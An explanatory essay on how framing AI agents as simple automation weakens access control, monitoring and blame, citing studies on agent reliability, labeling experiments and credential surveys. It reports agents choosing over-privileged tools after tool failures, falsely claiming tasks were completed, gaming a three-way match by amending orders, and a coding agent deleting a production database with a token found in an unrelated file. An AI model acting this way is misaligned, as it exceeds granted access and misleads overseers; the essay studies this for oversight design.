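# How treating AI agents as simple automation distorts organizational oversight

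## What separates an AI agent from scripted automation

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that receives a goal and chooses its own steps toward it, using tools that act on files, accounts or other systems. Scripted automation is software that follows steps people fixed in advance, such as a job that runs every night at two or an office bot that copies figures from one screen into another. Offices have run scripts for decades and have habits for governing them. Someone creates a login for the script, tests it, watches for error messages and otherwise leaves it alone. The same managers now oversee agents in the same departments, sometimes within the same software. If they think of an agent as another script, they may govern it the same way. The agent could then end up with too much access and too little checking, and when it does damage, people could look for the cause in the wrong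 place.

Agents already do routine office work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues found organizations using them to process documents, handle customer queries, search knowledge bases and write production code. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists well over a hundred enterprise agents, including one that matches invoices to orders and another that settles disputes with suppliers, rejecting the invoice or creating a credit memo if necessary.

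### One invoice, handled twice

Before a company pays a supplier, its accounts department compares the purchase order, the warehouse's receipt and the invoice, a check called a three-way match. Suppose a company ordered 100 chairs at $100 each on order 4471, and 95 arrived. The supplier bills $10,450 for all 100 chairs plus $450 in freight, and mistypes the order number as 4417.

A script reads the order number on the invoice, looks up order 4417, finds nothing, and moves the invoice to a list of exceptions with the note "order not found". A clerk deals with it on Monday. If the number had been right, the script would have compared the totals, found a gap larger than its tolerance, and put the invoice on the same list. It can't check whether 4417 was a typo for 4471, because nobody programmed that step.

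Suppose an agent is given the same job, with the instruction to reconcile the week's invoices and clear whatever it can. Its first choice is how to handle the bad order number. It can search the orders by supplier and amount, and settle on 4471. For the five missing chairs, it might find an email promising them for next week and count them as delivered, pay for ninety-five, or hold the whole invoice. For the freight charge, it could read the contract or just look at what the company paid last time. To close the item, it can post the payment, write to the supplier or ask a clerk. If its login allows, it can also amend the purchase order to $10,450 and mark the chairs as received, so that all three documents agree. This last option produces a perfect match and a clean report, but it is the one an auditor would object to most.

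Real invoice work involves many such choices. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests accounting reconciliation, and about a third of its cases contain a deliberate contradiction between documents. The right answer in those cases is to flag the conflict and produce no balance sheet. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can build agents. In its supplier-invoice task, the model isn't given the rule for which invoices a person should stop and review, and has to get it from the customer.

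A programmer could write a branch for every case above. The two systems differ in who settles each question, and when. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) places office bots and agents on a continuum according to how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task the system decides at run time. The global bank whose platform trials the paper describes counts a system as agentic if it works out a sequence of actions by itself and those actions change the state of other systems. The second condition matters because an agent can enter a mistake directly in the ledger, while a chatbot's mistake has no effect outside the chat until somebody acts on it. Reid and colleagues define an agent by its loop of planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating.

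In practice, the line between agents and scripted automation is less clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an intermediate design, the workflow, in which an AI model performs certain steps in a fixed sequence, and recommends starting with it. Most of the enterprise deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were workflows. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that makers of office-automation platforms have added blocks that call AI agents. So a process that the finance department bought as automation may contain an agent, and a product with "agent" in its name may be mostly script, in which case oversight habits developed for automation could suit it well.

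### What a picture of a machine is for

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do and how it will fail. It lets people use a system without inspecting it. Accounts staff, for example, rely on a rough idea of what the reconciliation script does instead of reading its code. Cannon-Bowers and Salas, summarizing the psychological literature, describe mental models as a source of expectations and a basis for deciding what to do. AURA Lab's *Mental Models*, a university teaching page, points out that a mental model need not be accurate to be useful. Trouble starts when it no longer matches what the system does. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues began a study of petrochemical plant operators by defining a mental model as an understanding of how something works. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the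 Mental Model Matrix*, accounts from eight operators led them to add how the system fails and what the workarounds are. A manager who expects a failing system to send an error message has a reason not to check the ledger when no message comes.

Misframing a system means putting it in a category whose usual assumptions don't hold for it. Calling an agent a script is one example. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) finds that organizations often confuse agents with chatbots and so treat them as passive assistants. Some firms make the opposite mistake and call them employees.

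### Five assumptions that suit a script

The script picture carries at least five assumptions, and each one makes some cheap control look sufficient.

| Assumption about a script | Control it justifies | How an agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Its code fixes its steps | Review the code once, before launch | It picks its route while it works, so no reviewer saw the route in advance |
| The same input gives the same result | Test a sample, then trust the rest | It may hold an invoice on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday |
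| Permissions it does not use stay unused | Issue one broad, lasting login (a service account) and leave it | Any permission is a possible route; the right to amend orders becomes a way to make totals agree |
| Failure shows as a stop or an error message | Watch the error log and the exceptions list | It can report an invoice as reconciled when it posted nothing, or posted the wrong amount |
| A fault traces to a coder or an operator | Ask who wrote it and who ran it | The goal, a document it read, the model, a tool or the reviewer may each have contributed |

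These assumptions are only rules of thumb, even for scripts. A script with the wrong tolerance can overpay a supplier for a year without anyone noticing. But the assumptions mostly hold for scripts because office bots, as Ali and colleagues note, are deterministic, and they tend to break when someone redesigns the screen they work on. How badly agents violate the assumptions has to be measured, and it differs from row to row.

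There is strong evidence that AI agents do not reliably follow fixed steps or produce repeatable results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and many that could solve a task did not solve it every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 professional tasks five times with each of five models. Depending on the model, the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks. Newer models varied too. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on the recorded run, but 21 of those results did not hold across all five runs. The exact rates call for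 some caution, because the model that varied on 46% of tasks varied on only 25% in a separate, larger round of runs, and both benchmarks use hard tasks. Agents should be more consistent on a simple three-way invoice match, but the difficult invoices are the ones that most need an agent.

Whether an agent uses permissions it doesn't need depends heavily on the model. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent has six tools that can each do the job, three of them with more authority than necessary. Six of eleven models chose one of the more powerful tools too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

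Temporary tool failures can lead an AI agent to use a more powerful tool than its task requires. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' behavior in the same scenarios with and without such failures. One task is to change an employee's manager in the personnel system. The ordinary tools go through the HR workflow, with its checks and audit log, while a stronger one writes directly to the employee database. When every tool worked, one mid-sized open model used a powerful tool in 6% of scenarios. When the ordinary tools each failed once with a temporary error, it switched to a powerful one prematurely in 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.5%; it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. The tools were simulated, and stronger models have since come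 out. The third assumption therefore holds for some models when their tools work, but a temporary outage can be enough to break it, so it is a poor basis for giving an agent a permanent login.

When AI agents fail, they often report success, so an accounts department that checks only its exceptions list would miss those failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told customers with what the database showed afterward. In 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases, the agent said it had done the job. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. The contrast suggests that an agent's surroundings matter as much as the model, although it rests on a single telecom setting. The study used older models, but Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims of completion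 for every model they tested, on between 17 and 55 of 97 tasks.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on finding the source of an agent's errors, describes an agent that checked a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The amount matched the order, and the agent declared the three-way match satisfied. But the supplier's record carried a flag calling for a procurement review, and the order showed procurement approval as still pending. The paper locates the root cause in the written procedure the agent followed, which was out of date. It let invoices under $50,000 through the standard process, while current policy required a review above $25,000. A script with the old threshold would have made the same mistake, but the mistake could have been traced to a number in the code and to whoever wrote it. With the agent, one could blame whoever failed to update the procedure, the model for passing over two warnings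 in its own search results, or the people who let it approve invoices without a second check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argues that responsibility lies in a different place for each.

### The claim, and what would count against it

None of this shows that managers think of agents as scripts, or that doing so affects their decisions. The claim is that how a manager categorizes an agent determines what the manager expects of it, and that those expectations shape how much access the agent gets, how closely people monitor it, and what they blame after an incident. If the claim is right, a manager who thinks of an agent as a script should grant it broader and longer-lasting access than a manager with the same agent, budget and deadline who does not. The first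 manager should also rely more on error alerts and look for a bug or a careless operator when money goes missing.

A researcher can test the first link by asking managers what the agent will do with the chair invoice before asking what access it should have. Research outside offices gives the link some support. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, 2026), participants predicted an algorithm's behavior better the more closely their mental model matched its real design. But many predicted well with a partial match or none, so a wrong mental model does not guarantee wrong expectations. If managers who call an agent "just automation" still foresee that it might amend a purchase order, the first link does not hold.

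The more serious challenge comes from explanations for excess access and weak monitoring that don't require anyone to mistake agents for simple automation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. Narrow access has also been impractical. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. Excess access also long predates agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that software projects run, had more permissions than they needed. Most of those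 workflows are scripts, and their owners were right to treat them as automation. The figure alone can't show whether organizations carried a habit over from scripts to agents or grant too much access to everything, regardless of category. Weak monitoring can also be explained by people's tendency to relax around any machine that has worked well for a while (complacency) and to take a lack of alerts as a sign that all is well (automation bias), whatever they call the machine.

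Separating the effect of a mistaken view of the agent from the effects of haste and cost requires a comparison in which only one thing changes. If managers tighten controls after someone corrects their view, with no extra time or money, the mistaken view was part of the cause. If they can already describe accurately how the agent might go wrong and still give it the broad login, or if controls improve only once narrow access becomes quick and inexpensive to set up, haste and cost explain more. Case studies are weaker evidence, partly because the causation may run backward. A manager who needs the invoices cleared by Friday has a motive to call the agent a script, and an investigator who later finds the word "automation" in the approval form cannot tell whether the manager approved the agent because of that belief or used the word to justify the approval.

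## How managers decide what kind of thing an agent is

A manager who writes "automation" on an agent's approval form probably adopted an existing category. The firm may already have a standard form for the scripts it runs. The vendor's brochure or the chief executive may also use the word. Researchers have studied these influences mostly with other technologies. They know more about how a label changes what people expect of a system than about how it changes the way people supervise it.

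### New software seen as old software

*Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993; published in a journal in 1994) is an influential account of how such categories take hold. It defines a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that members of an organization use to understand a technology, including what it is, why the firm acquired it and what using it daily will involve. Unlike an individual's mental model, a frame belongs to a group, because people who train and work together tend to understand a technology in the same way. Technologists and users in one firm can therefore hold different frames for the same product.

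The idea is based on a case study of a consulting firm of more than 10,000 people, called Alpha in the paper. Alpha had bought Lotus Notes, which combined email with shared databases and online discussions, and hoped that consultants would use it to stop solving the same client problems separately. The research covered five months of 1991 in one large office, from before the installation into early use, and included more than ninety interviews.

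Before Lotus Notes arrived, consultants compared it to software they already knew. One asked whether it was a new version of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, and another called it "big email". Once they had it, they mostly used it as email and made little use of the shared databases, which were why the firm had bought it.

The technologists understood the product much better, but they skipped precautions because of how they framed it. They saw Notes as an "end user" tool, partly from their own experience and partly because Lotus marketed it that way, so they kept training to a minimum. The chief information officer held that it raised no new privacy or security issues because the firm's norms on client confidentiality would extend to it. A senior technology manager added that Lotus had not indicated that other customers worried about security. The consultants, however, worried about who could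 open a database of colleagues' pay and reviews, and whether a court could subpoena their research opinions. A firm that gives an agent a service account because all its other software has one would be reasoning much as Alpha's technologists did.

The case can't establish that frames caused any of this. Alpha either promoted its consultants or pushed them out, and it valued billable hours. One manager had worked 600 hours of overtime that year and had no time to explore new software. The technologists were under pressure to install Notes quickly, and a security review would have slowed them down. Haste and incentives can therefore explain much of what happened, just as they can explain why an agent is given a login with broad access. Orlikowski and Gash also inferred people's frames largely from interviews in which those people explained their conduct, so it is hard to separate their beliefs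 from their justifications.

A case the paper cites from earlier research gives a better reason to think that frames have some effect of their own. Executives at Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, were so sure their product was superior that they did not take electronic calculators seriously until the company was close to failure. They misjudged the threat even though they had every incentive to see it accurately.

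Orlikowski and Gash also point to research in which early interpretations of a technology quickly became fixed as people built them into routines. If the same is true of agents, the category on the first approval form could matter for years, because later staff would inherit the agent's login and review schedule without deciding what kind of thing it was.

### The words vendors and leaders use

Companies now often describe agents as staff. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. Microsoft has marketed "autonomous agents" as a way to "scale your team", the bank BNY Mellon says it has "digital employees" in payments, and Amazon advertises "intelligent teammates" in Amazon Connect. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its agent had a job description and performance targets like anyone else.

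Sellers also have a reason to make ordinary software sound more advanced than it is. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 article in The Verge about a report claiming that 40% of Europe's "AI startups" did not use AI. There seems to be no comparable count of plain automation sold as "agents". Buyers who find that several of their "agents" are scripts may learn to ignore the label, and then treat a product that really does choose its own steps as another script. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

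Leaders often call agents employees because they assume a humanlike AI will feel less foreign to workers, or because they want to signal ambition to investors and customers, according to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the same research as Wiles. The software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones, then partly retreated after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

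*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, reports a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Of these managers, 31% said their organization framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The sample came from a professional network and covered only two departments, so these figures may not hold for firms in general.

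Some firms in the same survey put AI in more than one category. Among managers whose firms had agents on a chart, 51% said their firm framed AI as a teammate and 76% said it framed AI as a tool. In the other firms, the figures were 24% and 56% respectively, and about a third of managers saw no clear position. A manager in a firm that uses both terms has to choose between them when an agent needs a login or a reviewer.

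How managers classify an agent has little to do with how it works. Wiles and colleagues note that an "AI employee" is often the same technology as an agent that a person operates, with a formal role added. Their example is an invoice agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes approval memos and can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves. Another firm could run the same software under the name "accounts payable automation".

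Matthew Kropp, who led the research for Boston Consulting Group, told Rogelberg that AI is "just a piece of software" and that a person must answer for what it does. That is sound advice about responsibility, since nobody can discipline or fire an agent. But a manager could also take the phrase to mean that the agent will do the same thing every time and raise an error when it fails. Managers who classify an agent as software may therefore assign responsibility correctly but misjudge how the agent will behave.

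### Experiments that change only the word

Langer and colleagues varied only the label in two online experiments with laypeople, mostly in Britain. In one, 397 participants each saw a single term out of ten and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. They received no description of any system, so they had only the word to go on. The averages for four of the terms were:

| Term | Complex | Controllable by people | Humanlike | Competent |
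|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |

The contrast between "automated system" and "artificial intelligence" most closely resembles the contrast between automation and agents. Participants thought an automated system was simpler, less humanlike and somewhat less capable than artificial intelligence. They did not think it was significantly easier to control, although they thought a "computer program" was. The term Langer and colleagues used made no significant difference to how well participants expected the system to perform, compared with a human, at thirteen tasks such as predicting the weather or judging job interviews.

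Two of the original questions bear directly on the difference between a script and an agent. One asked whether people could predict the system's results, and the other whether it acts independently. The researchers dropped both from the analysis because the answers did not fit well with answers to the other questions on their scales. The published averages therefore don't show whether the word "automated" makes people expect predictability, the expectation that matters most here.

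In the other experiment, 622 participants read about Chris, whose employer used a system either to assign maintenance work in a factory or to rate calls with customers. The text called the system by one of six terms or replaced it with a human manager. Every version said that the decision was made "autonomously without human intervention". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

Average trust in a system that rated Chris's calls was 2.48 when it was called "artificial intelligence", 3.06 when it was called an "algorithm" and 3.67 when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". "Automated system" scored 2.77, which did not differ significantly from "artificial intelligence". The task affected trust more than the term did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" rose from 2.48 to 4.94 when it assigned maintenance work instead of rating calls, an increase about twice the largest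 gap between any two terms for the call-rating task. Of the six terms, people trusted "sophisticated statistical model" most for rating calls but least for assigning maintenance.

These results suggest that a label can shift what people believe about a system when they know almost nothing else about it, though the effect depends on the job the system does. The label probably matters less to a finance manager choosing an invoice agent, who has seen a demonstration, a price and perhaps a security questionnaire. But an executive who approves forty software requests in an afternoon may know little more about each than its name.

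*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) examines what the names of driver-assistance systems seem to permit drivers to do. It draws on telephone interviews conducted in 2018 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. The interviewers asked about five systems by name, without mentioning the carmakers or describing what the systems did. All five combined steering with speed control and required the driver to stay attentive.

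Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random. InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. The figure for Traffic Jam Assist was 21%, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. 6% thought napping would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

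The answers did not match how the systems were designed. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", Claims Journal (2019) reported. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, according to The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019). Yet far fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

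Some of the gap may reflect Autopilot's fame. By 2018 it had been in the news for years, partly because of fatal crashes, so people could have been answering from what they had heard about Teslas. The interviews were also by telephone, and what people call safe in an interview may differ from what they do in a car. Still, about half of them inferred from a product name what they could safely do. A manager who decides from the word "automation" that nobody needs to review the agent's payments would be making the same kind of inference, and it would lead to similar neglect.

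### The "AI employee" experiment

Wiles and colleagues also measured how well managers checked work. About a week after the survey, in January 2026, 857 of the 1,261 managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

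Managers in the same department reviewed identical documents, except for an introduction that randomly credited the work to an AI tool, an AI employee named ALEX-3, or a human employee named Alex. After the review, they decided whether to ask for another reviewer and divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

The measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the manager flags:

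F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of documents contains ten errors, and a manager flags five passages, four of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4, and F1 is 0.53. F1 is low if a manager misses most of the errors or flags nearly everything.

Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or on requests for extra review, and no clear effect on how much accountability they accepted. An effect appeared only when the researchers separated managers whose firms already listed AI agents on a chart from the rest.

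| Measure | Firms with agents on a chart: score under the tool label | Same firms: change under the AI employee label | Other firms: change under the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Share of errors caught (recall) | 37% | −7 points | +2 points |
| Requests for extra review when a wrong request cost something | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | +1 point |
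| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

In relative terms, accuracy fell by about 16% and requests for extra review rose by 44%. The gap between the two groups of firms is statistically significant at the 5% level for accuracy and the 1% level for review requests. The accountability result is the weakest of the three, significant only at the 10% level.

Wiles and colleagues propose that a tool's output feels like the manager's own work, whereas an employee's output feels like work that somebody else should have got right. Emma Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that a person who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but one who calls the spreadsheet Steve may believe that Steve made it. The researchers expected this effect only where managers found the label "employee" credible. A manager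 in a firm with no agents on its organizational chart may take "your AI employee" as a figure of speech.

Some managers who requested reviews may have been avoiding responsibility, while others may have correctly sensed that they had missed errors. When a request carried no penalty, almost everyone made one. In the version with stakes, managers who requested a review gained reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Wiles interprets the extra requests as managers "kicking it down the road", but these managers had also done worse, so asking for help was more often the right decision. In firms with agents on a chart, the AI employee label raised the share of managers whose decision fit their own performance by about 17 percentage points.

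The subgroup result has another weakness. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to firms. Firms with agents on their charts were larger and more often in technology or finance. Their respondents were also more junior, with 43% in the lowest of three management grades, compared with 30% at other firms. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, the technology industry and firm size did not produce the same pattern, but their tables contain no such check for seniority. There is reasonable evidence that the label affected these managers, but less that the chart was the reason.

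The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the final sample came from such firms, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the factors the team balanced when assigning labels, and a firm's use of charts is not one of them. The analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the team chose this comparison before seeing the data. Knowing this would be useful because the average effect is near zero and there are many possible subgroups.

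The introductions also differed in more than the label. In the tool version, finance managers read "you used an AI tool", which they had only recently started using. In the AI employee version, ALEX-3 had drafted the budgets, had been a direct report for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The label therefore changed along with the manager's role, from author to supervisor, and the length of time the system had been in use. Managers might check a new system's work more carefully than that of one they had worked with for six months, whatever it was called.

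In the human version, Alex had also spent six months on the team and appeared on the chart, and that description did not reduce accuracy. Time on the team and a reporting line therefore don't seem to be enough by themselves to reduce it. The comparison isn't exact, because managers also read that Alex was a recent hire, and ALEX-3's description had no equivalent detail. Six months may also mean something different for software, since a manager might assume that the firm would have withdrawn a bad system by then.

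These details come from a March 2026 draft labeled preliminary. A July version has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and HCAMag reports the same 16% drop from it. Some press claims go beyond the March draft. Krass writes that managers inspected the documents most carefully when they believed a human had written them, but in the draft the human label did not change average accuracy. Rogelberg reports that the AI employee label made people more worried about their jobs, but in the draft the randomized label had no detectable effect on that worry, which was correlated with how leaders talked about AI.

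Even with these reservations, the experiment is the best direct evidence that a label can change how managers check an AI system's work. In the firms where the label had an effect, managers who believed they were using a tool caught more errors and accepted more responsibility than those who believed they were supervising an AI employee. This result does not support the idea that thinking of agents as ordinary software is the dangerous mistake. A firm that started calling its agents "tools" instead of "employees" might improve its reviews.

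The tool label may affect how responsible managers feel, but it did not make them check thoroughly. Under that label, managers in those firms still missed 63% of the errors, and managers elsewhere missed 58%. They had limited time, but they knew their task was to find mistakes.

### The missing test

"Tool" and "automation" are different categories. The tool in the experiment was a generative AI system that wrote budgets from earlier reports and planning guidelines. The description didn't suggest that it followed fixed steps or gave identical results each time, and managers had reason to expect errors because they had just started using it. A manager who thinks of an agent as a script would expect far fewer surprises, so the experiment can't show whether that belief weakens oversight.

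The managers in the Wiles experiment also did not supervise a system that took actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust in machines concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. The managers had to judge only correctness, because every document was a draft waiting for their approval. They did not choose what the system could access or decide how to monitor it after launch.

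No published experiment appears to have described the same system as "automation" to some managers and as an "agent" to others, then measured how much access they gave it or how closely they watched it. The nearest evidence is the comparison between the terms "automated system" and "artificial intelligence", but its participants were laypeople and did not supervise a system.

A direct test could reuse much of the Wiles design. Managers would read the same description of an invoice agent, including its history and human owner, with only the word for it changed. They would then choose its permissions, how long its login lasts and how many payments a person should check. Half of each group would also read that the system picks its own steps and may handle identical invoices differently. If "automation" led to broader access only among managers who had not read that explanation, the label would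 have worked by creating a false expectation. If the gap remained among managers who had read it, the label would be affecting their decisions in some other way, perhaps because they use it to choose which of the firm's existing procedures to follow.

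## How access is granted when an agent is treated as a script

Most companies already have a procedure for giving a program access to their systems. An administrator creates a service account, which is a login made for software instead of a person, and attaches permissions to it. The program signs in with a password or key that may stay valid for years. A reconciliation script in an accounts department, for example, might have a service account that can read orders, post payments, amend orders and delete records. The script needs only the first two permissions, but the administrator gave it a general "finance" role because that was quicker than choosing individual permissions. The script has standing access, meaning it holds all four permissions all the time.

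This breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. With a script, the extra access often does no harm on its own. If no line of the code deletes a record, the permission to delete is never used. The danger comes from people, such as a thief who steals the key or a programmer who changes the code. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency, traces numerous security incidents to lost or misused long-lived credentials. But an administrator who considers only what the script will do has good reason to leave the login unchanged.

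An agent with the same login can use any of those permissions, including the right to amend the order for the missing chairs.

Agents also commonly get access through a shared key. Programs often sign in to outside services with an API key or bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. If five programs share a key, the service's log may not show which of them acted, and cancelling the key cuts off all five. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent that can read files may find them.

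The other approach is to let the agent run under the login of the employee it is helping, which gives it all of that employee's access. A clerk may have the right to amend orders because suppliers occasionally get a price wrong, and the company relies on the clerk's training and respect for auditors to prevent abuse. The agent gets the same right without the training, and the log records its actions under the clerk's name. Scripts that people run on their own laptops have always had their users' access too, but a script can use it only for what its code contains.

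### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose that on any one task an agent has a chance *p* of using a harmful permission it does not need. Its chance of completing the task without doing so is 1 − p, and its chance of completing *n* tasks without doing so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of misuse per task (p) | Over 200 tasks | Over 5,000 tasks | Over 50,000 tasks |
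|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a script whose code never uses the permission) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An agent that handles 100 invoices a day will handle 5,000 in ten working weeks. If it misuses the permission on one invoice in a thousand, it will almost certainly do so at least once in that time, but it has an 82% chance of getting through a trial of 200 invoices without misusing it. A manager who tests a sample and then trusts the rest, which is reasonable with a script, would probably approve the agent.

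The values of p are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for agents doing ordinary invoice work. Yang and colleagues found much higher rates, but in scenarios written to offer agents more powerful tools than they needed.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent and that p is the same for every task. Real failures tend to cluster, for instance during an outage or around one supplier's confusing invoices. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent never misuses the permission and a 50% chance that it misuses it on one task in 500. The average is still one in a thousand, but the chance of any misuse over 5,000 tasks falls from 99% to about 50%. If misuse does occur, there will be about ten cases instead of the five expected under the simple formula. A clean record over the first few months is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

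An administrator can reduce the risk by removing the permission or granting it only when a task requires it. If the chance of misuse is one in a thousand per invoice, and the agent can amend orders only while it works on the 50 of 5,000 invoices that require it, the chance of at least one misuse drops from 99% to about 5%. Someone who pictures the agent as a script has little reason to restrict the permission, because for a script the figure in the first row of the table is already zero.

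### What companies report

Security staff say that many agents work under broad or borrowed logins. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

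Respondents could name more than one kind of identity that their agents use. The most common, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which belongs to a particular piece of running software. Shared or generic service accounts followed at 43%, while 36% said agents had their own identities and 31% said agents ran under a human user's identity.

In the same survey, a quarter of respondents said that predefined rules or automation logic determined what an agent could do at their company, and 23% said the agent got the permissions of whoever made the request. Only 18% said that access depended on permissions given to the agent itself. A third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never.

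Companies that treat agents as scripts would likely give them shared service accounts and apply automation rules to them. Letting an agent use a person's login looks more like treating it as an extension of that person. Treating agents as scripts may therefore explain some of the excess access, but not all of it.

The survey's finding that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's needs care, because it counts everyone who did not say they could tell them apart "very clearly". The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* omits that qualifier. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

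Of the security staff surveyed, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). This figure measures opinion, and nobody compared the permissions agents held with the ones they used.

A survey paid for by a vendor can show that these arrangements exist and that the people responsible for security worry about them, but it is weaker evidence of how common they are. Aembit profits if buyers believe that agents have too much access, and people who choose to answer such a survey may be more concerned than their colleagues. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Also, 18% of respondents said their organization used no agents, so some answers may reflect expectations more than experience.

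### The database deletion of April 2026

According to the AI Incident Database, on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume and searched for a token that would allow the deletion.

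The agent found a credential in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The database held live customer data. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the software. Crane writes that PocketOS did not know the token could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if it had known. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest level available.

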